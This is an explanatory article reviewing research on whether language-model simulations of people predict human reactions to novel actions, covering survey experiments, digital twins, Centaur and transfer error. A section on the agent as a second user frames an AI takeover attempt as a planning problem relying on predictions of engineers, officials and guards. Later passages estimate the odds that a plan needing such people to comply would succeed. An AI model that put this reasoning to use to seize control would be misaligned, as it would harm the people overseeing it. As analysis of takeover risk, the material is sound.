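# Can an AI that predicts familiar human behaviour be trusted to predict reactions to unprecedented actions?

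## What is the question, and what counts as an unprecedented action?

A simulated human is a model that outputs what a person or group would say or do in a described situation. Today the model is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Social scientists use simulated humans to try out surveys and experiments, and firms use them for market research and political polling. In many studies the simulated answers come close to those of real people. But the person who most wants a prediction is often considering something that nobody has done before, so there are no human responses to check the model against. Anyone who consults a simulation in such a case must decide whether its accuracy on familiar behaviour justifies trusting it. The same question applies to AI systems that plan using their own internal model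 of people.

### How a language model stands in for people

The simplest method is to give a language model a persona. The researcher writes a few first-person lines on the speaker's age, sex, education and politics, adds a survey question and records how the model continues the text. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using backstories that matched the demographic data of real survey participants. Together, the many profiles formed a virtual population, which they called a silicon sample.

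A richer method puts a record of one person into the prompt. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used it in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 adults in the United States, had an AI interview each one, and built a simulation of each person from the transcripts and survey answers. Researchers often call such a simulation a digital twin.

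Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself by continuing its training on records of past behaviour. Centaur, for example, is the open model Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned on data from 160 experiments with human subjects, according to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict as an outside expert would, instead of speaking in the first person, because companies train their models to be agreeable assistants, which makes them poor at imitating disagreeable people.

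### What "validated" means

Fidelity is how closely the simulated responses match those of real people on a stated measure. The measure matters because a model can do well on one and badly on another. For example, it may predict the direction of an effect correctly but get its size wrong, or match the average answer but produce too narrow a spread of answers.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain a less obvious way for this to happen. Suppose a model predicts charitable donations and guesses one dollar too high for supporters of one party and one dollar too low for supporters of the other. If the two groups are the same size, the average error is zero, but the estimated gap between the parties is off by two dollars. In general, when an analyst regresses the outcome on a single variable Z and the model's error is ε, the estimated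 coefficient is off by Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z). An error that rises or falls with Z therefore distorts the result even if it averages zero. When Z marks which version of an experiment a person received, such an error distorts the estimated treatment effect, which is the average difference in response that an experimental change causes. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which model-made labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals computed from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

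Validating a simulated human means comparing its output with human responses that the model was not given. How hard the test is depends on what the testers hold back. They can hold back people, so that the model is given data from some participants in a study and predicts the responses of the others. They can hold back questions, as Park and colleagues did when they tested each simulation on surveys and experiments that the same person had completed. They also had participants take these twice, because a simulation can't be expected to match a person's answers more closely than that person's own answers match each other. Testers can also hold back whole studies, which is harder because the task is then new to the model too. Centaur was tested on both held-out participants and held-out experiments.

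It is difficult to test a language model on experiments that were not in its training data. The training text may include a published experiment and its results, so a correct prediction may owe more to memory than to an understanding of behaviour. In the review by Anthis and colleagues, only one of 53 studies tested the model against people on scenarios that were new to it. The makers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a setting is out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the data used to train or test the model in ways that can make its predictions inaccurate.

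### From settings A to M to setting N

The inference under examination runs as follows:

1. In settings A to M, the model's responses matched those of real people on some measure.
2. Setting N is similar enough to A to M for the match to carry over.
3. Nobody has acted in setting N, so there are no human responses to compare.
4. Therefore one can trust the model's output for N as a prediction of what people would do.

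Hullman and colleagues call this pattern validate-then-simulate, a term they take from Kozlowski and Evans's *Simulating Subjects* (2025). The second premise asserts transfer, meaning that predictive accuracy survives a change of setting. The argument depends mainly on this premise, but the studies that Hullman and colleagues examined often leave it implicit. The change of setting varies widely in size. Some researchers go from one version of a game to another with more rounds. Kozlowski and Evans consider using simulations where human evidence is hard or impossible to get, including evidence of past or future attitudes. Centaur's makers wrote that a model could predict behaviour "in any experiment expressible in natural language".

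Statisticians would accept one version of the inference. Researchers list every variant of a game that they can make by changing, say, the number of players and the size of the budget. They draw some variants at random, collect human responses to those, and measure the model's accuracy. They can then use ordinary sampling theory to calculate a confidence interval for average accuracy across the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the variants. This works because they could have collected human responses to any variant on the list, whereas they could collect responses to an action nobody has taken only if someone took it.

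Tom Stafford, in *Predicting human behaviour* (2026), reports a talk by Dokyun Lee, who argues that language models succeed only by recalling cases in their training data or interpolating between them. Neither is evidence that they can extrapolate, which means correctly predicting cases beyond the data. The more novel the case, the less data there is to validate a prediction against. Stafford adds that predictions about truly novel situations, where they would be most valuable, will be "useless".

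The argument does not support that last step. If nobody can check a prediction, its accuracy is unknown, but not necessarily low. Stafford cites Newtonian mechanics, which covers cases far from those that first supported it because it captures what produces the motion. Whether a language model has learned anything comparable about people is an empirical question, and a match in settings A to M does not settle it either way. Stafford also grants that the difficulty applies to every method of predicting behaviour, so human experts would face it too.

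### Three policy problems

Economists faced this difficulty long before language models existed. *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects, and Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Heckman and Vytlacil, 2005) begins with three tasks, which *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy* (Heckman, 2010) numbers P1 to P3. We can illustrate them with a bus company that raised its single fare in one town from £2.00 to £2.20 last year.

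P1 is to judge the effects of a policy already carried out, such as how many journeys a bus company lost because of a fare rise. Economists call this internal validity. P2 is to forecast the effects of a known policy in a new place, such as the same fare rise in a coastal town, and this is external validity. P3 is to forecast the effects of a policy that has never been tried, such as the first bus fare in a country where buses have always been free. Heckman and Vytlacil explain the distinction using a history, the set of all pairs of a policy and an environment that people have experienced and documented. P1 concerns a pair in the history. In P2 the history includes the policy, but not together with the new environment, and in P3 it does not include the policy at all.

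An unprecedented action is one of a kind never taken before, so there is no record of how people respond to it. Predicting the response is therefore a case of P3. A test on held-out participants from the same experiment resembles P1, and a test on a new population resembles P2, so success at either does not establish success at P3.

P3 is not hopeless, and Heckman remarks that policy analysts have to solve it daily. The method is to restate what is new in terms of something old. Suppose that no college has ever charged tuition, and that a student enrols if

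Y₁ − Y₀ − B ≥ 0,

where Y₁ − Y₀ is the gain in lifetime earnings from college and B is the tuition fee. A fee of $10,000 enters this rule exactly as a $10,000 fall in the earnings gain would. The earnings gain has varied in the past, and analysts know how enrolment moved with it, so they can forecast the effect of a fee that nobody has ever paid.

The forecast requires that the fee and the earnings gain affect the choice in the same way, and that students keep choosing by the same rule. The Lucas critique is the classic argument that people may not keep to the same rule. The new value must also fall within the range that history covers, or the analyst must assume a shape for the curve beyond it. Heckman and Vytlacil call the problem "intractable" when a policy has components that cannot be related to anything observed.

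### A ladder of novelty

Every action is new in some respect, even if only in its date, so it helps to distinguish degrees of novelty. The bus company example can illustrate them. Suppose a language model, given profiles of the town's passengers, has matched their recorded response to the fare rise from £2.00 to £2.20. The company now asks it about a different action.

1. New people. The fare goes up by the same 20p in a town whose passengers were not in the data.
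2. New wording or amounts. The fare goes to £2.80, or the notice at the stop speaks of a "fuel surcharge" where the old one spoke of a fare rise.
3. A new task of a known family. Passengers choose between three kinds of season ticket. The model has no match with people on this choice, but researchers have studied many choices like it.
4. A new combination of familiar parts. The fare changes by the minute with crowding, the company takes it automatically from the passenger's phone, and it pays part of it back when the bus is late. Passengers know each of these from taxis, subscriptions or trains, and have never met them together. The parts may interact: a refund could make the changing price seem fair, or the automatic payment could make it seem like theft.
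5. An action that changes what people believe about the actor and the rules. One evening the driver locks the doors and announces that getting off costs £2.

The order of the rungs is approximate. Moving to a country where hardly anyone owns a car, on rung 1, could reduce accuracy more than the season tickets on rung 3, and a real case can belong to several rungs at once. Some actions on rung 5 also have precedents. For example, a bank that freezes its customers' accounts changes their beliefs about banks, but historians can describe how customers have reacted to past freezes. The hardest case for a simulated human is an action that changes beliefs in this way and has no precedent.

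The £2 charge for getting off the locked bus takes the same amount of money as a £2 fare rise, but it presents passengers with a different problem. They are working out what sort of company this is, whether it is allowed to do this, what it might do next and what the other passengers will put up with, rather than whether the journey is worth the price. Some may pay, some may ring the police, some may force the doors, and many may stay away the next morning even if the company has apologised. An analyst who followed the tuition example too literally would forecast the same loss of passengers from the charge as from the fare rise. Heckman and Vytlacil's method assumes that the choice of policy does not alter the characteristics of the environment in which people respond, which they call autonomy. If passengers' beliefs about the company count among those characteristics, the charge for getting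 off violates the assumption.

A language model can draw on more than fare data. Its training text also covers kidnappings, strikes and riots, so it might well predict, correctly, that passengers would be angry. But no record of fares can confirm the rest of its answer, such as what share of passengers would pay quietly, or how many would join in once the first one kicked at the door.

### Two users of the prediction

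An analyst in a ministry, firm or university who simulates a population is not part of the situation being simulated. Anthis and colleagues mention that such a person might use a simulation to pilot large policy changes or explore possible futures. The analyst can usually treat the output as provisional, and can survey some real people, try the policy in one district, and drop it if the response is bad. Hullman and colleagues describe a cautious version of this practice, in which simulations only help researchers choose which study to run next on human subjects.

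An AI agent that plans its own action is in a different position from an analyst. Its only model of people may be what it absorbed in training, with no separate simulation for anyone to validate. The people it predicts will be reacting to the agent itself. An analyst can run a small trial as a safeguard, but a trial by the agent could reveal its plan. And if the agent compares many possible actions and takes the one with the best predicted reaction, it will tend to pick actions for which its predictions are too favourable.

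The second user matters to the dispute over AI takeover because a takeover attempt would belong on rung 5 and have at best partial precedents. In such an attempt, an AI system would try to seize control that people would not knowingly give it. It would have to act on untested predictions of how engineers, officials, soldiers and the public would respond. Whether errors in those predictions would make the attempt fail depends partly on how much the plan needs people to behave as predicted.

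## How accurately do language models predict people in familiar kinds of study?

The best evidence for the accuracy of simulated humans comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups of people and compare their answers. In July 2026 Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer published a test in *Nature* that used 70 such experiments from the United States. The original teams had all preregistered their studies (recorded their plans before collecting data) and used nationally representative samples. Together the experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants.

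### Average effects

Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of imaginary participants, along with each experiment's text and answer scale. They averaged the simulated answers for each version of an experiment and took the difference between the averages as the predicted treatment effect.

These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. A correlation of 1 means predictions and real values lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, had reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of 476 effects, and journalists still quote that figure.

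GPT-4 did much worse on size. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that it estimated the effects to be around twice as large as they were. A strong correlation leaves room for this, because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number does not change the correlation at all. Suppose that the bus company tests five notices urging passengers to buy tickets by phone, and a model predicts the results:

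| Notice | Real rise in phone sales (percentage points) | Predicted rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| C | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| D | 4.0 | 8.1 |
| E | 6.0 | 11.8 |

The model ranks the notices correctly, and the correlation is 0.999. But its average error is 3.2 points, as large as the average real effect. If the company only wants the best notice, it will correctly choose E. If a notice must raise phone sales by at least 5 points to pay for itself, the company will also approve C and D and lose money on both.

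If the model always doubled the effects, the company could simply halve its predictions. It would need results from real passengers to learn that the factor is two, and some reason to expect the same factor next time. (Statistical calibration uses a sample of human responses for this kind of correction.)

Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an article on the study in the German newspaper taz. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differed.

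Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried a harder set of 15 megastudies, large studies that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. taz describes the megastudies as field experiments, which measure what people do in everyday settings rather than how they answer a questionnaire. Planners usually care about what people do, so the weaker result is probably the better guide for them.

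Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, simulated 156 experiments from psychology and management using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, with similarly mixed results. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73–81% of main effects, which are the effects of changing one thing, but only 46–63% of interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. The simulated effects were again too large. Where the original researchers had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant effect in up to 83% of cases.

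The last figure is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether an action will have any effect. Most published experiments report an effect, so a simulation that nearly always finds one will agree with most of them. That agreement is weak evidence that the simulation can recognise an action that does nothing.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. With n people in each of two groups, a standard test divides the difference between the group averages by s√(2/n), where s is the spread of answers within a group. Simulated people often give answers that are too alike, which makes s too small. A researcher can simulate as many people as the budget allows, which makes n large. Either can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

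A model can also describe people's opinions well and still be wrong about what changes them. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) compared GPT, Claude and Gemini models with people on 11 interventions, measuring beliefs, actions and support for policies. How well the models reproduced the pattern of responses did not match how accurately they predicted the interventions' effects. A model may have learned from its training text that about 70% of people support a policy, without having learned whether a particular message would raise that to 71% or to 80%.

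### Prediction or memory?

Training-data leakage occurs when a model predicts an experiment's results well because they were in its training data. Leakage can be subtle. Even if the results of a particular experiment weren't in the training data, a replication, a textbook summary, or typical answers to the same questionnaire may have been.

To check whether GPT-4 was only reciting results, Ashokkumar and colleagues looked separately at the experiments that had not been published or posted by its training data cutoff. The correlation remained high, which is strong evidence that GPT-4 was doing more than reciting. The review by Anthis and colleagues suggests that such checks are rare.

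Researchers can also obtain predictions before the human data exist, so that the model cannot have memorised the answers. Rotem Monsa and colleagues had GPT-4 write personality questions based on a psychiatric manual and an astrology textbook, and predict the average answer to each. They then gave the questions to 600 people. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports correlations between predicted and real averages of 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. The researchers cautioned that predicting average answers does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

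Researchers can also check for memorisation by changing the information in the prompt, since a model that merely recalls a result should respond little to the change. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, a study of 125 countries, used altered and missing inputs and three other checks for memorisation. Anthropic retired one of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, after the researchers had submitted the paper, so they had to run a later test on its successor. Other researchers may be unable to repeat a result from a retired model.

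Leakage is harder to rule out for newer models. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, reports Hewitt's explanation that these models' training data include more of the recent studies and that some models can search the web during the test. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online.

An experiment that passes these checks may still be of a familiar kind. For example, an unpublished study of attitudes to immigration may resemble hundreds of published ones. Tests on new tasks, including those of Centaur, show more about how far a model's predictions hold beyond familiar questions.

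### Distributions and group behaviour

An average hides how much people differ. In Miller's article, Nicole Meister, a Stanford researcher, says language models can't match the variation in human answers. When asked to pick a number, they choose from a narrower and more predictable range than people do. Meister and her colleagues got more realistic variation when they asked a model to simulate the answers of 30 people at once, or to state the likely distribution of answers. They did better still when they showed the model how the group had answered a related question, but this requires having that data. Fine-tuning also helps. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model matched the distributions of answers in unseen studies 36% more closely.

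The spread of behaviour matters most when people respond to each other. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of the people. The players are connected in a network, and each chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Two neighbours who both cooperate earn 7 units each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator earns nothing. If both defect, neither earns anything. After each round, the players learn what their neighbours chose.

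The researchers tried nine models, which behaved very differently from one another. They used the closest match to the human data, a version of Llama 4, for the rest of the work, so their results show the method near its best. Cooperation among the simulated players fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people.

The simulated individuals behind this curve were less realistic than the curve. On a regular grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between individuals of 17.0 percentage points. The simulated players averaged 29.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. On an irregular network the simulated spread was much closer to the human one, at 14.8 points compared with 15.8. But when the experimenters shuffled the players' neighbours every round, the simulated spread was far too narrow on both networks. The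 simulated players also reacted differently than people did to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of them with players who chose at random made some of the measures more realistic, but the rest still did not make decisions the way people do.

A model can predict a total correctly and still be wrong about the behaviour that produces it. Suppose that in one town 40% of bus passengers always pay and the rest never do, while in another every passenger pays on a random 40% of journeys. The bus company collects the same amount in both. If it then bans anyone an inspector catches without a ticket, after a few months the first town will still have its reliable payers, but the second will have hardly any passengers left. A model of the first town that assumed its passengers behaved like those in the second would predict revenue before the ban perfectly, but be badly wrong about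 the ban's effect.

### Individuals

The best-known result for individuals is that of Park and colleagues, whose 1,052 interview-based simulations reached 85% of people's own two-week consistency on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The figure is a ratio:

relative accuracy = (match between simulation and person) ÷ (match between the person's two sets of answers)

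The 85% figure therefore does not mean that the simulations answered 85% of questions correctly. In Twin-2K-500, a later dataset with digital twins of more than 2,000 people, the twins had an average accuracy of 72% but a relative accuracy of 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) raise two doubts about Park and colleagues' result. The data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The model's training data may also have included the well-known surveys and experiments used in the test.

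Peng and colleagues then ran a larger test of their own. They invited the people whose answers make up Twin-2K-500 to take part in 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Each person's twin had that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, and answered the same new questions as the person.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between twin and person, divided by the length of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they represented. To see what the personal data added, they repeated the test with less information:

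| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score 0.629, so an accuracy of 0.748 is only a modest improvement. Using the 500 answers did not make predictions significantly more accurate than using 14 demographic details. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people.

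The twins did better on averages, but still not well. The average twin answer differed from the average human answer by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking roughly ten randomly chosen people. Asking ten people a familiar question costs little, so the twins would save little money.

Park and colleagues reported a much higher correlation, partly because they correlated each person's simulated and real answers across questions, whereas Peng and colleagues correlated them across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone in a survey agrees that theft is wrong and disagrees that buses should be free only on Tuesdays. A model that gives every person the same two answers would score very well across questions, although it could not tell any two people apart. The correlation across people is therefore more relevant to anyone who needs to know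 who will object.

Other tests of individuals have also produced impressive scores that a crude rule could beat. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a 2026 study of 1,511 adults in Serbia, who told researchers how they would react to 56 invented social media posts. On average, 27 models matched 70.7% of the reactions, while always guessing the most common reaction would have matched 79.3%.

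The researchers then asked the better models only whether each person would like or dislike a post. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were right about 67% of the time. People liked nearly 70% of the posts, so always guessing "like" would again have been more accurate. But that guess never identifies a dislike, so it scores only 50% when likes and dislikes are given equal weight. The best models scored about 65.5% on that measure, so they could tell likes from dislikes to some extent. Giving the models more detailed profiles barely improved their predictions.

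Unusual people are even harder to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models read a person's Facebook posts and complete a 60-question personality test as that person. The models did better for people who scored near the middle on each trait. For people with very high or low scores, the predictions often stayed near the middle, or were good at one extreme and poor at the other. Giving the models more of a person's posts did not consistently reduce the errors.

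### Have newer models closed the gap?

Many of these results come from old models. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and two models from 2024. Di Cursi and colleagues published in 2026 but still used GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Weak results from these models could understate what current models can do.

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed American adults on 20–26 January 2026, then put the questions to digital twins based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Appendix B* (2026) lists 23 questions on which at least one model had an average error of 5 percentage points or less, including Donald Trump's approval rating and concern about the cost of housing. Some were about recent policies, such as a pause on visa applications from 75 countries, so the successes were not limited to questions that pollsters have asked for decades. Answers to questions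 about such policies tend to follow party loyalty, which may have made them easier to predict.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on partly different questions. When two models disagree, a user needs the actual survey results to know which one is right. Pew asks in the title of its full report whether AI can stand in for survey-takers, and answers "Not Really".

Together with the Serbian study, this is evidence that the difficulties persist in models newer than GPT-4. It does not show how a 2026 model would do on the 70 experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues used. Even a higher score would be hard to interpret, because the experiments' results are now public.

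### Which kind of accuracy does a planner need?

Language models are best at predicting how average effects rank, which is all a charity needs to choose between two appeals. If a ministry is deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost, it also needs to know the size of the effect, which the model is likely to exaggerate.

Some plans depend on the few people who behave unusually. If cooperation rates among the human players on the regular grid followed a bell curve with the observed average of 36.8% and the real spread of 17.0 points, about 6% of players, or roughly 36 of the 625, would cooperate in less than a tenth of rounds. With the simulated spread of 6.9 points, the expected number would be well below one. A planner relying on the simulation would conclude that such people do not exist, even though the simulation had the average exactly right. If one determined objector can stop a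 plan, this error matters more than any error in the average.

Other plans depend on particular people, such as a guard or an official. Suppose a twin predicts whether someone is more or less compliant than the typical person. If the predictions and the real behaviour follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, the chance of being right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is about 56% for r = 0.197, against 50% for a coin toss. For a plan that needs ten such predictions to be right, and assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of success is about 0.3%.

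That calculation assumes that people divide evenly on the question. Often they do not, and then a planner may need to know very little about individuals. If 95% of people in the guard's position would follow a routine instruction, the planner can put the chance that ten of them all do so at about 60% without knowing anything else about them.

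## How accurate are they when the task is new?

Researchers have tested predictions of human behaviour in situations that differ by varying amounts from the data behind the model. The tests closest to that data change only the people or the amounts of money, the two lowest rungs of the ladder of novelty. Others use games that nobody had played before, or moves that a player never made. None of these tests reaches the fifth rung, where an action changes what people believe about the actor and the rules.

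### New people and new amounts

Economists have a measure that suits the lower rungs. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, call each source of data a domain, such as one group of participants or one way of framing a choice. They fit a model in some domains and use it to make predictions in another. The transfer error is the model's average error in the new domain:

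e = (1/m) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the prediction rule fitted in the old domains, the m pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are situations and responses in the new one, and ℓ measures how far off each prediction is. One can also divide e by the error that the same kind of model makes when fitted to the new domain's own data. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that having no local data made the errors 50% larger.

They applied the measure to 44 groups of participants from 14 published papers. Each participant had stated certainty equivalents, which are the sure payments they would value as highly as various lottery tickets. Someone might value a 50% chance of £100 at £40. They tested four models, none of which was a language model. Two were economic models, expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, which use a theory of choice to calculate a lottery's value from its prizes and probabilities. The other two were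 machine-learning methods, often called black boxes, which find patterns in the data without one.

The black boxes predicted better when the training and test data came from the same group, but the economic models were more reliable when the data came from different groups. The likely ranges of error overlapped, but the black boxes' ranges extended to substantially larger errors.

Andrews and colleagues then looked for the reason. When they kept only samples in which different groups had valued the same lotteries, the two kinds of model predicted almost equally well. When the groups had valued entirely different lotteries, the economic models' advantage grew. New lotteries therefore reduced the black boxes' accuracy more than new people did. The Lucas critique is relevant to why a theory of choice might help here. Likewise, the bus company has more reason to worry about a fare outside its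 data than about charging a familiar fare in a new town.

They can also guarantee how large the transfer error is likely to be, but only under an assumption about where the new domain comes from. The simplest version assumes that all domains, old and new, come from the same unknown source, like names out of one hat. Errors between known domains can then stand in for the error to come. Suppose an analyst has n domains, the model trains on r of them at a time, and a share τ of the errors between known domains fall below some limit. The error in the new domain will then fall below that limit with a probability of at least

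τ(n − r)/(n + 1).

With 44 groups, training on one group and τ = 0.95, the guarantee is about 91%.

Someone planning an unprecedented action cannot assume that it came out of the same hat. Andrews and colleagues relax the assumption by letting a given kind of domain be up to Γ times more or less likely as the target than among the known domains. The analyst must then use a more pessimistic limit on the error, and the guarantee falls to

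τ(n − r)/(n + Γ²).

For the same 44 groups, it is about 59% when Γ is 5 and 28% when Γ is 10. If the new situation is of a kind that could never have appeared among the known domains, no finite value of Γ is large enough, and the formula gives no guarantee.

### New wording

A change of a few words also belongs on the second rung, but it can change the whole meaning of a situation. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took short moral scenarios that language models had rated much as people do, and made small wording changes that greatly altered their meaning. A similar change would turn a driver who locks the doors to keep a thief out into one who locks them to keep a passenger in.

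When a scenario's meaning changed, people's ratings changed with it, but the models' ratings stayed much closer to the ones they had given the original scenarios. This was true even of Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. The models' earlier agreement with people must therefore have depended partly on the wording. Schröder and colleagues chose changes that were likely to expose this weakness, so their result doesn't show how often an ordinary new scenario would mislead a model. But a planner describing an unprecedented action will often use words that usually describe something more familiar.

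### Centaur outside its training data

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, then tested it on three kinds of change. They gave a familiar decision task a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. They added a third option to a task that had two in the training data. They also tested it on logical reasoning, which the training data did not include. These tests fall on the second and third rungs, and in all of them Centaur predicted people's choices better than the same Llama model without the fine-tuning.

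In most of these tests, however, Centaur predicts a person's next choice after receiving that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. People are fairly consistent, so a model can score well by continuing the pattern, whether or not it uses the task description. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this by replacing the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed the new instructions would have predicted J every time. Centaur kept predicting the choices people had made under the original instructions, often better than specialised psychological models did.

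This evidence has two weaknesses. Centaur did best with the original instructions, so the instructions made some difference. The prompt also still included the person's earlier choices, which plainly weren't all J, so even a good judge of people might have ignored the instruction to choose J every time.

A harder test is to have Centaur play a whole experiment by itself, using only its own earlier choices as context. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* and found that the behaviour it generated differed systematically from people's, even though it accurately predicted a person's next choice when given their earlier ones. That ability is of little use at first for an unprecedented action, because nobody has yet made any choices in response to it.

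### Games that nobody had played

The most careful test on the third rung began with the 11–20 money request game, in which two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. Asking for 20 is the safe choice, but a player who expects the other to ask for 20 does better with 19, which pays 39. A player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call each step a level of reasoning: 20 is level 0, 19 is level 1 and 18 is level 2.

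Arad and Rubinstein, who introduced the game in 2012, tried it on 108 students. The table compares the students' requests with the game's equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

| Request (shekels) | Students (%) | Equilibrium (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 11–14 | 13 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 25 |
| 16 | 6 | 25 |
| 17 | 32 | 20 |
| 18 | 30 | 15 |
| 19 | 12 | 10 |
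| 20 | 6 | 5 |

Language models play the game differently from people. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play it 1,000 times each. The advanced models tended to choose 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose choices varied even more than people's. Asking the models to think step by step usually did not make them more human-like. Changing the language of the prompt changed some models' choices, although the rules were the same. Centaur also failed to reproduce the human pattern.

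Gao and colleagues suspect that memory explains some of the earlier successes of language models. The models they tested could recite the instructions of more famous games that test the same kind of reasoning, but not those of the 11–20 game. In one of the more famous games, other researchers had found that language models reasoned at least as deeply as people. The models Gao and colleagues tested date from early 2024, so newer ones may do better.

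Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started from the same failure. Without special instructions, GPT-4o chose 19, a sensible answer, in 87% of plays, whereas people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Manning and Horton therefore tried, in three stages, to use theory to make the model's answers vary as people's do.

1. They wrote ten instructions, most of which told the model how many levels ahead to reason. One, for example, described a player who varies between levels 1, 2 and 3.
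2. They found the mixture of instructions whose simulated choices best matched the 108 students. The player who varies between levels 1 and 3 received 47% of the weight, and one who varies between levels 0 and 5 received 34%.
3. They checked the mixture on two variants of the game, for which Arad and Rubinstein had also published human data. They did not adjust the weights again.

The third step is meant to catch instructions that fit one game by accident. Manning and Horton showed this with ten simulated players, each of whom always picked one fixed number. The right mixture of these players matched the students perfectly, but did worse on both variants than GPT-4o without instructions, because it could not respond to a change in the rules. They also tried famous people from history, but the best mixture, which was 89% Julius Caesar, hardly fitted even the original game. The mixture based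 on levels of reasoning passed the check, reducing the gap between simulated and human choices by 84% in one variant and 71% in the other.

They then invented four similar games with smaller numbers and collected choices from 955 people online. The mixture reduced the gap by 53–73%. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the online players' choices better than the students' choices did, even though the students had played nearly the same game, which suggests that human data from a close precedent can also be a poor guide.

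For the largest test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the payments and the rule for the bonus. In some games, both players earn the bonus if their numbers add up to an even number. In others, a player earns it by choosing a number that is, say, exactly three higher than the opponent's. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. They reused the earlier mixture of simulated players, which they had built months before the games existed.

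They scored each method by the probability it had given to the choices people actually made. If one method gives probability p to a choice and another gives q, the comparison is the average of log(p/q) over the people in a game and then over games, converted back into a ratio. The mixture beat every alternative:

| Alternative method | Mixture's probability ÷ alternative's |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 |
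| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 |
| Equilibrium | 1.38 |
| Treating every option as equally likely | 1.22 |

The cognitive hierarchy model is an established theory in which players at each level respond to a mixture of players from all the levels below. Manning and Horton had to take its main parameter from earlier research, and a different value might have improved its predictions. The comparison with this model was also the only one they had not preregistered.

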